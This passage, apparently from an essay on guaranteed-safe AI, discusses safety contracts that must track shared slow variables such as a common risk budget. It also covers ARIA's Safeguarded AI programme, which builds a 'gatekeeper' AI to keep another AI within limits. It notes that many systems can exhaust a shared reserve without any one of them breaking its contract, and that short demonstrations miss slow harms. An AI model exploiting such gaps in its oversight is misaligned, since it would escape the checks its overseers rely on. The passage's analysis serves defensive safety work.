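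The contracts also have to pass on the slow variables, such as how much of the risk budget is left, and cover systems that run at the same time. If a thousand AI systems may each use 0.1 per cent of the same emergency reserve, they can use up all of it without any of them breaking its own contract.

This matters for Ammann's suggestion that many narrow applications could together let guaranteed-safe AI cover a fairly broad range of uses. Designers are more likely to find the important slow variables in a narrow domain. But each additional system becomes part of the environment that the other systems' models have to describe.

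The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets out a programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, ARIA wants to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, with AI systems that improve both performance and robustness. Success would be good evidence that a gatekeeper can be useful in practice. But a year-long demonstration couldn't directly test for harms that take ten years to appear, so assurance against those harms would still depend on the world model.
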